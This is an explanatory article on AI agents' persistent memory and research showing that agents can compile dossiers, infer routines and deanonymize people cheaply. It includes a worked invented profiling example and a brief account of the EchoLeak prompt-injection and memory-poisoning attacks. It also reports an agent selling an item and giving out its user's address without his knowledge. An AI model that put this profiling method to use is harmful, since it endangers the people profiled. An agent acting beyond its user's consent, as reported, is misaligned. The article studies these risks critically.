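# Persistent memory in AI agents and its use for surveillance, profiling and harmful coordination

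## What an agent's persistent memory is and whom it can be used against

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks. It can search the web, open files and send messages, and it works in a loop until it finishes or someone stops it. Persistent memory is information that an agent can save in one session (a continuous run or conversation) and read in a later one. It may be kept in a text file, a database or a commercial assistant's built-in memory feature. Developers add it so that agents can continue long projects and adapt to their users. An agent can also use it to build up a file on a person, including someone who has never used an agent.

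### Why a model needs a separate memory

A language model is trained before its public release, and chatting with it does not ordinarily change it. What a user tells it must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at one time, and the window empties when the session ends. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, compares the window to human working memory, which holds only a few items at once. Persistent memory adds storage outside the model without changing the model itself. Software saves some text to a file, and a later session copies part of it back into the window along with the user's new request.

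A larger context window does not replace persistent memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it improves recall within a session, but nothing in it carries over automatically to the next. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent, could paste the whole history back in every time. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with its own memory system, also called RecMem. On a set of 500 long conversations, averaging 115,000 tokens (word fragments) each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.2% on questions about the past when it had the full history and 76.8% when it had only the notes that RecMem selected. It also read about 5,900 tokens per question instead of 112,000. Building the notes took about 365,000 tokens per conversation, so if all tokens are priced equally, RecMem is cheaper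 overall by the fourth question. On a second set, with much shorter conversations, the full history scored higher, at 84.2% to 81.1%. GPT-4.1-mini is a small and by now old model, and the gap may be different on current ones, but a memory system still saves money for anyone who repeatedly consults months of notes.

### The life of one stored item

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, acting, sharing and forgetting. A memory of a peanut allergy can illustrate these phases. The example comes from Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?*, a help page for the French company's assistant, Vibe.

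The user mentions the allergy in passing, and the agent writes it down. It might do this on request, or because the software summarises each chat and keeps whatever looks useful. Agents can also save things they see on a web page or receive from another agent. The wording may change when a note is saved. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim with more confidence than the user had, so "I might be allergic" could become "is allergic".

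Next, the system stores the note. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems that keep each entry as text together with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close to each other. It capped the store at 200 entries by default and removed the oldest first. RecMem instead keeps every exchange word for word and has a language model write a summary only when a new exchange closely resembles several earlier ones (five, in the setting for casual conversation). Subjects a person keeps returning to therefore get the fullest record.

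Weeks later the user asks for a dinner recipe. The software turns the request into an embedding, finds the nearest entries and puts them into the context window; In and colleagues used the top five. The model reads these entries and leaves out the peanuts. Sometimes a retrieved note influences the model more than it should. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instructions and determined which tools the agent used.

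Memories can also be shared between accounts. Meta says on a help page that its assistant remembers details across all the accounts a person has added to the same Accounts Center, the company's tool for linking them. Deleting a chat may not delete the memories drawn from it. In the Firefox browser's assistant, according to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, memories are stored apart from the chat history, so a user has to delete them separately. Even then, copies may remain in summaries, search indexes and logs. A single remark can also affect many notes. In one experiment in the survey by Lin and colleagues, the system deleted everything it had derived from a forgotten passage. Forgetting 1% of the conversation removed 73% of the derived notes when the system had summarised whole sessions at a time, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

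### Facts, events and skills

Researchers call stored facts about a person, such as an allergy, semantic memory. Dai and colleagues distinguish it from episodic memory, which records events in chronological order, including when they happened and how a topic developed over several conversations. In and colleagues add experiential memory, which holds skills and strategies that an agent distils from past work. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent loads and follows again.

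An agent used to watch someone might store a fact ("works night shifts"), a record of an event ("posted from the ferry terminal on Tuesday") and a skill, such as a routine for checking the same five accounts every morning. A skill may contain no personal data, so a rule against storing personal data would not cover it, yet it makes the next person easier to watch. Skills are also hard to remove. In a study that Lin and colleagues summarise, agents learned new skills from their old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance because the skills derived from them remained.

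Who owns the memory store matters just as much. In a commercial product, the provider (the company that supplies the model or the assistant) decides what goes in. Mistral, for example, designed Vibe not to remember social security numbers or banking data. In February 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories that users could read and edit, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. According to Ireri, Google, xAI and Anthropic introduced equivalent features between February and August 2025.

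An operator with a private database sets the rules alone. Dai et al. and In et al. have both published their code, and RecMem works without retraining the model it is used with. An agent also doesn't need a purpose-built memory system. When Lin et al. switched off the dedicated memory interface in a study of agents with harmful goals, some of the agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files instead. An agent may therefore still retain information after a product's memory feature is turned off.

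### Three routes to harm

An operator can use an agent against other people. Ireri recounts a 2024 experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum. A language model first inferred each recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The users did not know they were part of an experiment, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish. Preliminary results suggested that the tailored messages were up to six times as persuasive as human ones. The Zurich team needed each profile only long enough to write a reply, but an operator whose agent has persistent memory can keep the profile and add to it over time.

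Whoever holds an assistant's memory can use it against the assistant's own user. The lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI did this. According to the complaint, as Ireri reports it, ChatGPT's memory was on by default, "stockpiled intimate personal details" about Raine and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri cautions that it is difficult to draw a definite causal link between memory features and harm.

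Outsiders can also read or alter an agent's memory. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the Washington think tank New America, describes the EchoLeak incident, in which someone hid instructions in an email and the agent that processed it revealed private details from past conversations. In an attack that researchers call memory poisoning, text planted on a web page may end up in an agent's notes and steer what the agent does weeks later. Memories can also leak without an attack. In experiments with synthetic users that Lin and colleagues describe, a system that searched one shared pool of memories returned one user's entries to another.

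These routes call for different safeguards. People whom an operator is watching have no settings through which to control the agent's memory, so their protection has to come from the law and from the model provider, which can refuse or monitor such work. The provider can do little if the operator uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider's supervision. Users who worry about the company behind their assistant need limits on what that company may keep and do. Protection against outsiders depends on access control and provenance, a record of where each stored item came from, when, and on whose authority.

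Protecting one group can even make it harder to protect another. Meta (2026) plans a version of its personal agent, Muse, that encrypts all of a person's data with a key only that person holds, so that Meta cannot read it. This would protect users from Meta, but it would presumably also keep Meta from noticing if a user's Muse was compiling notes on a former partner.

### Why harmless facts add up

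Much of what agents store looks trivial. New America gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment using a preference for mornings from the calendar, a usual means of transport from a navigation app and insurance details from a health app. Each fact reveals little on its own, but together with the booking they indicate when the person will be away from home, how they will travel and that they may have a medical problem. Privacy scholars use the term "aggregation" for combining separate, harmless facts into a revealing whole. Memory matters here because the facts rarely arrive together, and an agent without it can combine only what turns up in a single session.

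To test memory systems, In and colleagues generated histories of 20 simulated users talking to an agent for up to 32 months. These histories show how much about a person an agent's memory might contain. The conversations are about subjects drawn from a list that includes health, personal finance, legal affairs and relationships, and the longest history contains 146 facts that a good system should retain. Although the users are simulated, the researchers checked their list of subjects against industry reports on how people use AI.

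Aggregation explains how a file becomes revealing. It does not settle which uses of the file are wrong, since a doctor, too, puts scattered facts together. For that, many privacy researchers turn to contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. It holds that privacy is intact when information flows by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Five parameters describe any flow:

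- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or under a legal duty

Change one of them and an ordinary flow can become a violation, even if the information was never secret.

Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let the agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger stood outside Robb's house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given out his address and sent the buyer an automated "Yep, I'm here!" Sellers often give buyers their addresses, so neither the recipient nor the type of information was unusual. The failure was in the transmission principle,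 the terms on which information is shared. Robb had expected the agent to check with him first, but he had granted it an "always allow" permission without understanding how much that covered. The address came from his Marketplace profile, not from notes that Muse had written, so this was a failure of permissions more than of memory. Memory creates more opportunities for such failures because it is designed to carry information from one setting into another. In another of New America's examples, a user asks for help finding a physical therapist, and the agent later brings up that request, unprompted, during an application for disability accommodations.

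The theory is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Ireri observes that people disclose different things to different people, and that one person rarely knows another across a whole lifetime. An agent with a single memory for work, health and family has no such boundaries unless someone builds them in. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to add them with memory that stays within one project.

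### What memory researchers say about their own systems

Some of the people who build these systems have warned of this danger. In and colleagues write that long-term profiles could be used for "intrusive surveillance, unwanted psychological profiling, or targeted behavioral manipulation". Dai and colleagues warn that persistent memory "may be misused for profiling or surveillance".

Both warnings appear in the papers' discussions of ethics and risk, and they are informed judgement, since neither team measured the danger. Dai and colleagues ran their system only on public test sets, and In and colleagues worked with synthetic people. Slightly more evidence supports a narrower worry, that a stored profile draws out further disclosures. In simulations that Lin and colleagues describe, agents repeated or took for granted what they had stored about a user, and the replies this prompted strengthened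 the profile.

The remedies in both papers, such as consent, access controls and the ability to delete entries, mostly protect the agent's user. They do little for someone who appears in another person's store and doesn't know it exists.

### Personal agents by late 2026

Until recently, such stores belonged mostly to chatbots that responded only when prompted. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which runs on its own cloud computer, connects to a person's email and other apps, and can act while its user is doing something else. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that this took a month and a half. The figure covers accounts, not regular use, and how much the average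 Muse has stored is not public.

OpenAI followed with agents called Dots, which also work inside the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Both companies offer controls. Muse users can tell the agent to forget specific things, and Meta says it does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Dots users can stop the agents from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips reports that this does not automatically delete what an agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

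Unlike the 10 million account holders, the people who write to them did not choose to sign up. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's messages also takes in what friends and relatives wrote, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Nobody has published a count of the people affected, but anyone who writes to a Muse user with a connected inbox could be among them.

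## How an agent builds and updates a file on one person

An agent can search for information about a person as well as collect what arrives in its user's inbox. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called IcebergExplorer, which starts from a person's name and employer and searches the public web. It then compiles a dossier, a file of facts and inferences about one person drawn from several sources. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, present it as an auditing tool with which people can find out what a stranger could learn about them, but a stranger could use the same method.

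### The goal in symbols

Chen and colleagues treat profiling as a search problem with a goal that they can write down:

π∗ = arg max |π(K₀, S) ∩ G|, over all strategies π

- K₀ is the seed knowledge, here the name and employer.
- S is the whole body of public sources, most of which have nothing to do with the person.
- π is a strategy, meaning a rule for what to search for, open and write down next.
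- π(K₀, S) is the store of facts that the agent ends up with if it follows that strategy.
- G is every true fact about the person that someone could discover from S, including facts that take some inference.
- ∩ keeps only the facts that are in both sets, and the vertical bars count them.
- "arg max" picks out the strategy with the highest count, and π∗ is the name for that strategy.

In words, the best strategy is the one that ends with the most true facts in the store.

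The formula neither rewards nor penalizes a false entry, and it counts an award as much as a home address. It also treats G as fixed, although the facts about a person change over time. No one has a complete list of what is discoverable about a real person, so Chen and colleagues could not measure what share of G their agent found. Instead, they counted the facts it stored and checked whether each one was true. They call IcebergExplorer's strategy optimal but offer no proof. It is a sensible procedure that they designed by hand.

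### What happens in one round

IcebergExplorer works in up to five rounds. The store in round t, written Kₜ, consists of labelled entries, such as "employer" with the employer's name beside it.

Each round begins with a language model writing search queries. The model receives the seed K₀, the current store Kₜ, the queries it has already tried and a note from the previous round about what is still missing. It can therefore use earlier findings to write new queries. Once the store contains a person's field of study, for example, the model can search for the name together with that field and find pages that a search for only the name and employer would have missed. The model receives the seed in every round because ambiguous results could otherwise lead the search to somebody else with the same name.

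Reading every page a search returns would take a lot of compute, so the model first scores the short preview that comes with each result. It scores the preview for relevance to the seed, novelty compared with the store, and how promising the page looks as a source. The agent opens only pages whose total score is high enough. The model then extracts the passages about the person and checks again, more strictly, that they concern the right person. The agent adds links from pages that pass this check to its reading queue.

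Next, the model compares each item of new evidence with the store. It adds facts that the store lacks, replaces entries when the new evidence is more recent or more detailed, and deletes entries that the evidence refutes or shows to be out of date. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent that only added facts would soon fill its store with repetitions and contradictions.

At the end of the round, the model reviews the whole store for gaps, which direct the next round's queries. It also tries to draw conclusions from facts found in different places. These conclusions go into the next round's update step, so the agent can build on them, but a mistaken conclusion can also affect what it writes down next.

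*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, an older system that keeps a store for a more basic reason, to avoid overfilling the model's context window. AutoProfiler reads a pseudonymous person's posts on Reddit or Twitter ten at a time and adds what it infers to a running profile. Later batches need only the profile, not the earlier posts, so the system could work through more than 1,500 comments by one person. When the researchers instead kept the agents' whole conversation in the window and cleared it whenever it filled up, accuracy on a set of synthetic users fell considerably. Chen and colleagues report no such test of IcebergExplorer without its store.

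### An invented example

Suppose an operator gives this kind of agent a woman's name, Nora Velling, and her employer, Northmere College. Velling, the college and the town of Larkmouth are invented.

In round 1 the agent finds a staff page describing Velling as a geology lecturer and a timetable listing her evening class. The closing review records that the store contains nothing about her life outside work.

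In round 2 the agent searches for her name together with "geology" and finds a choir's website. The site introduces Velling as the choir's resident geologist and mentions that she walks to rehearsals in Larkmouth. It doesn't give her address, but she presumably lives in Larkmouth if she walks to rehearsals there. The agent also finds chess results for an "N. Velling" of Northmere and wrongly adds them to her file.

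In round 3, a report on the chess league gives that player's age as 15, so the agent deletes the entry. A college newsletter about green travel calls Nora Velling a senior lecturer and mentions that she has sold her car. The review combines the timetable, the choir's website and the newsletter, and concludes that she goes home to Larkmouth by public transport after nine on Tuesdays. It suggests finding out which service she takes. In round 4, the agent reads a railway timetable, which shows only one late train.

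The table shows the store after each round, including the conclusions of that round's review.

| Entry | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Lecturer in geology | Lecturer in geology | Senior lecturer in geology (updated) | Senior lecturer in geology |
| Evening class | Tuesdays until 9 pm | Tuesdays until 9 pm | Tuesdays until 9 pm | Tuesdays until 9 pm |
| Hobby | – | Sings in a choir (added) | Sings in a choir | Sings in a choir |
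| Home | – | Larkmouth (added) | Larkmouth | Larkmouth |
| Chess | – | Plays in a league (added by mistake) | – (deleted) | – |
| Car | – | – | None (added) | None |
| Tuesday journey | – | – | **Home by public transport after 9 pm (added)** | Home on the 9:20 pm train (updated) |

The entry in bold is the first that doesn't appear in any single source. The agent could infer it only because it still had the class from round 1 and the town from round 2 in memory when it read the newsletter in round 3. The entry may be wrong, since a colleague might give Velling a lift. If it is right, a stranger can learn when and where to find her from a few pages that nobody would think of as private.

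### Stated, inferred and aggregated facts

Chen and colleagues sort what an agent can find into three tiers, which they picture as an iceberg. The tip is "direct identifiable information", which a source states outright, such as an email address or, in the example, Velling's job.

The next level down is "contextually inferred information", which a single source implies without stating. Velling's home town is one example. Chen and colleagues take another from earlier research, a blog post whose writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a distinctive feature of Melbourne's traffic, and the series indicates when the writer was at school, so a language model can infer the city and an age of 45 to 50.

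The deepest tier is "aggregated mosaic information", which exists only once someone combines sources, as with Velling's train. In a real case from one volunteer's dossier, IcebergExplorer followed a link from the volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. The account had weekday posts from cafés near a workplace in one city, weekend posts from another city, and regular reviews of expensive restaurants in both. From these posts the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked. Dates can also reveal private information. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, an agent built by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) put two of a volunteer's relationships on a timeline and found that they overlapped.

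People seem to mind the deeper tiers more. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants to imagine a stranger finding each kind of information in six situations, such as dating or interactions at work. The participants rated aggregated facts as the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether profiling someone from public data invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "very severe". The participants came from academic mailing lists and networks, so other groups may feel differently.

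The tiers describe how hard a fact is to work out, not how much harm it can do. A home address is dangerous even if it appears openly on a single page. The tiers are more useful as a guide to reliability, provided that the store records which entries are guesses. In Velling's file, "Larkmouth" looks as certain as "senior lecturer". In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) built an agent out of several language model components and had it keep extracted facts separate from inferences. They tested it on the public Facebook and LinkedIn profiles of 14 cybersecurity professionals. It scored 97.3% on stated facts, using a measure that penalises both missed and invented items, and 4.73 out of 5 on inferences. The two scales are not comparable, so the results don't show how much less reliable the inferences were. The sample was also small and drawn from the researchers' own network.

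### The test on 30 researchers

Chen and colleagues tested IcebergExplorer on 30 consenting people, picked at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference. They gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation, and annotators checked by hand every fact it stored. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, IcebergExplorer stored about 96 facts per person with 93% accuracy, for less than $3 per person. The model refused one of the 30 cases.

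| Who compiled the file | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

GPT-4.1 stored the most facts, but only about 80 of them were true, compared with about 89 for Gemini, so Gemini scored better under the formula. The claim in the paper's abstract of more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes holds for GPT-4o, but the Gemini version took slightly longer than the humans did.

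The human experts were three doctoral students in computer science, not professional investigators. They used slightly more pages per person than the Gemini version (14.6 against 12.8) and recorded nothing false. The difference therefore seems to come more from how many separate facts each side took from the pages than from finding them. A student might record "did a doctorate in Hangzhou, 2018 to 2022" as one entry, while an agent may well split it into several.

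The two GPT-4o rows are more informative because the model is the same. With GPT-4o, IcebergExplorer found nearly eight times as many facts as ordinary search did, at the same accuracy, but it also processed almost a hundred times as many tokens. The comparison shows that the whole procedure matters a great deal, but it cannot separate the effect of the store from the effect of reading more.

Many of the 96 facts were also rather harmless. The largest categories were accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and links to the person's own profiles and posts. In the survey of 60 participants, these scored 3.1 and 4.1 out of 7 for sensitivity, while health and finances scored 7.0. The Gemini version found nothing about anyone's finances, and only 59% of its entries were correct in the category that covers name, age, sex and ethnicity.

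Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists as something close to a worst case because this group leaves unusually rich public records. They then tested the agent on 30 volunteers of more varied ages and occupations, who checked their own dossiers. With GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three quarters of the volunteers came across information that had appeared online without their consent. The dossiers also had some persuasive value, as headlines that drew on them won 87% of blind comparisons against headlines written with no knowledge of the volunteer.

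All three models are now old (the Gemini version was a preview from March 2025), so a current model would probably find more about the same people. Someone with a common name and few public posts would still be much harder to profile than a conference author.

### From one search to continuing observation

Chen and colleagues profiled each volunteer once. The store becomes persistent memory only if an operator saves it and reloads it in a later session, which requires no new method but changes what the agent can do.

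In a rerun six months later, the agent starts with a whole dossier instead of a name. The novelty score keeps the agent from reading the same thing twice during a single run. In the rerun, anything already in the dossier also scores low, so the pages that get through mostly contain new information. If a choir in the town of Fennick now lists Velling as a member and her evening class has moved to Thursdays, the operator learns that she has probably moved house and when she now travels. A search without the old dossier would also find Fennick, but it wouldn't show that anything had changed.

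IcebergExplorer as published would lose part of this, because an update replaces the old value. After round 3, Velling's file no longer shows that she was a plain lecturer. *Time is Not a Label* (2026), which proposes a memory system that keeps the full history, criticises this kind of overwriting because it permanently erases earlier facts. An operator could preserve them by saving a dated copy of the file after each run. Memory researchers have also developed a tidier solution for ordinary assistants, which need to keep up with changes such as a user's new job. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes stores that track both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. When new information arrives, the store marks the old entry as expired but keeps it. Velling's home would then read "Larkmouth until about August, Fennick since".

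An agent can also add information about a person's past to the file. *Time and Space* (2026), on memory for personal agents, points out that an agent may read a document long after the event it describes, and that the facts in it may already be out of date. If the agent stores the date of the event separately from the date it read the document, it can use a 2019 newsletter found today to fill in the record for 2019 without overwriting current information.

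Intelligence analysts already want this kind of record. Casoria and Romano's list of 38 capabilities, drawn from intelligence doctrine and earlier research, includes spotting departures from a target's routine and recovering deleted posts. Their own agent built profiles of volunteers and predicted which personalised approaches each would prefer, but it did not test either of those capabilities.

The best available figures on how a file grows come from Du and colleagues, who grouped Reddit users by how much they had written and searched LinkedIn for people who matched the inferred profiles. For users with fewer than 300 comments, AutoProfiler inferred 28 attributes on average, and 88 LinkedIn profiles matched. For users with more than 800 comments, it inferred 99 attributes, and only 10 profiles matched. More material thus brought the researchers closer to deanonymization, or linking a pseudonymous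 account to a real person. But the study compared different people, five in each group, rather than following the same people over time, and heavy posters may also be more open about themselves in the first place.

A saved dossier also outlasts its sources. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers file erasure requests based on their audits, and publishers removed the original pages and later copies of them. This protects the volunteers from the next person who searches, but someone who had compiled a dossier a week earlier would still have everything in it. The agent's own delete operation is unlikely to help, because it responds to evidence that a fact is wrong or out of date, and a missing page provides no such evidence. If Velling persuades the Larkmouth choir to take down her name, the file still lists Larkmouth. An operator who kept the link can also see that the page has changed and may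 guess that she asked for it.

Deleted information can survive in web archives and copies on other sites, as well as in private dossiers. Chen and colleagues recount a complaint that an AI application returned someone's social media ID in response to a name and university, although the original post was gone. People can find public copies by searching for themselves and then ask for their removal, but they cannot do this with a file on a stranger's computer.

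Errors persist in the same way. About seven of the 96 facts in a typical dossier from the Gemini version were wrong, and the subject has no chance to correct them. In a rerun, each wrong entry would influence what the agent searches for and which pages it treats as relevant. New evidence might expose the mistake, as it did with Velling's chess, or the agent might collect more facts about the wrong person. The study ran the agent only once per volunteer, so it cannot show which happens more often.

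## The accuracy and cost of profiling many people

Few people have ever had a dossier written about them, mainly because nobody would pay for one. The average person "was never worth the effort of an investigation", as Paleka and colleagues write in their study of mass profiling. Even when the facts are public, someone has to find them, rule out people with the same name and combine what is left. The privacy that results from this expense is known in US law as practical obscurity.

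Courts have treated this obscurity as worth protecting. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which the EU's highest court told Google to drop an old newspaper notice about one man's debt from its search results. The court reasoned that a search engine can intrude on someone's privacy by bringing facts together, even if each is already public. Some US courts follow a similar idea, the mosaic theory, which treats long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, although any passer-by could have seen each trip.

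The protection was never complete. Data brokers assemble consumer profiles in bulk, face-search services index photos from across the web, and a skilled investigator can identify someone from scattered clues. But these methods needed specialised data or many hours of work, so investigating thousands of ordinary people in any depth was expensive.

### Earlier research on identifying people

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the best-known results. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles using a handful of films per person. A 2013 study of mobile phone records found that four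 points in space and time were enough to identify 95% of people.

All of these methods required data that was already organized in tables. Forum comments aren't, so someone had to read them, and investigators did that only for important targets. Language models can read them instead. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. Du and colleagues then built AutoProfiler, which inferred such attributes with 85–92% accuracy, but they still searched LinkedIn by hand to find who matched a profile. Lermen and colleagues automated the matching as well.

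### Finding the person behind an account

The researchers tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. These links let the researchers check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and usernames. The agent then used the summary to search the open web for the person. The researchers repeated the test with two smaller groups of Reddit users.

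One of these groups, made up of 25 academics, is small enough to show how the scoring works. The agent named the right person in 13 cases and the wrong person in 5, and gave no answer in 7. Recall is the share of all the people that the agent correctly identified, which was 13 out of 25, or 52%. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, which was 13 out of 18, or 72%. An agent that answers only when it is nearly certain will usually have higher precision and lower recall. Many people stay hidden when recall is low, but low precision is dangerous in another way, because each wrong answer attributes one person's posts to somebody else.

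| Whose accounts | People | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in anonymized interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent took minutes over work that could take a human investigator hours.

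The scientists in the last row are the only people in the table who were anonymous to begin with. The AI company Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI and published partly redacted transcripts. The researcher Tianshi Li had already identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who talked about past research and judged by hand whether its answers were right.

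Those 33 were unusually easy to find. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attempt to all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, which also cover creative professionals and the wider workforce. It found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, but that figure is uncertain because no list of the true names is available to check it against. *AgentDoxx* therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about known people, so that later studies can count the mistakes.

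### Searching tens of thousands of accounts

An agent that relies on a commercial search engine makes it hard to tell how much of the work the language model does. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that doesn't use web search. It takes two collections of profiles and looks for the same person in both, in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and summarises the details that could identify them, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
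2. **Search.** The software turns each summary into an embedding, the same technique that memory systems use to find relevant notes, and retrieves the most similar profiles from the other collection.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the profiles on this shortlist and picks the best match or none. In two of the three tests, a second check then looks at the chosen pair more closely.
4. **Calibrate.** The system ranks its matches by confidence, and the attacker discards those below a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off gives higher precision and lower recall.

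In the first test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people's Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, it reached 68% recall at 90% precision. At those rates, a search for 1,000 people would produce about 680 correct links, about 76 wrong ones and no answer for the rest. With all 89,000 accounts, recall fell only to 55%. The researchers also adapted the 2008 Netflix method to the same task, and its recall was 0.1%.

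Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the shortlist. With embeddings alone, recall on the full pool was about 26%. The paper gives two different figures for recall on the full pool at 99% precision, 45% in its main results and 33% in its analysis of pool size. Both are far higher than the older method's recall.

The second, much harder test used 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers reduced each user's posts to two lists of film reviews, one from the main forum and one from the smaller ones, and the system had to match the lists using nothing else. It achieved 8.5% recall at 90% precision. Recall was 3.1% for users with only one film in common between their lists and 48.1% for those with ten or more. This fits the idea that a growing file makes someone easier to identify. As in the AutoProfiler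 study, though, the comparison is between different people, and those who discuss many films may also write more distinctively.

The third test used the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users, each split into an earlier and a later half a year apart, and added 5,000 other users' profiles as distractors. The system matched a third of the users to their later comments at 99% precision. The older method matched almost none of them, even at 90% precision.

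### When most people have no match

In all these results, everyone the system looked for was somewhere in the pool. A real attacker usually can't know that. Someone who checks a company's employees against a forum will find that many of them have never posted there, and every employee without an account is another chance for a false match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect, which in simpler notation is:

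precision = mR / (mR + mW + (1 − m)F)

- m is the share of people who really have a matching account in the pool.
- R is recall, the share of those people whom the system links to the right account.
- W is the share of those people whom it links to a wrong account.
- F is the share of people with no matching account to whom it assigns one anyway.

Suppose that R is 60% and that W and F are both 5%. If everyone has an account, precision is 92%. It drops to 55% if one person in ten has an account, and to 11% if one in a hundred does, even though R, W and F stay the same. To prevent this drop, the attacker has to raise the cut-off and accept fewer matches.

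The researchers estimate that on the split Reddit histories their system could still achieve about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate seems too confident. According to the formula, it would require F to be about one in a million or lower, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match. That is too few to distinguish one false match per million people from one per 10,000, and at the higher rate more than nine in ten answers would be wrong.

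The people in the tests also differ from the people most likely to be at risk. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more in ordinary posts than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous accounts. They argue that a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about careful users than about careless ones. Even if they are right, precision could fall, because the system would make fewer correct guesses without necessarily making fewer wrong ones.

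### Dossiers on about 140 volunteers

Deanonymization identifies a person by name. Paleka and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the deanonymization study, examined what else an agent could find out once it had a name. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study, explains that these included commercial databases and services that search data from past leaks.

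The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. A typical one ran to 12,800 words with 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. They gave it an average accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to produce something similar. Antipov adds that 12% doubted whether a specialist could do it.

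The agent inferred some findings that weren't stated explicitly anywhere. It worked out one man's home address from his email domain, which contained an abbreviation of the street name and the house number. He said he didn't think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet. The agent also linked a woman to her father, a colonel, although she said neither of them had ever written publicly about the relationship. About 80% of those who answered had at least one such surprise, and the median number was 11. Twenty-seven percent thought the information in their dossier could do serious harm.

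All of these results come from volunteers, about a third of whom did not complete the questionnaire. Those who finished reading their 12,800-word dossiers may have had more interesting ones than those who stopped. The 30-hour estimate is also a guess, and most of the people who made it have probably never carried out an investigation.

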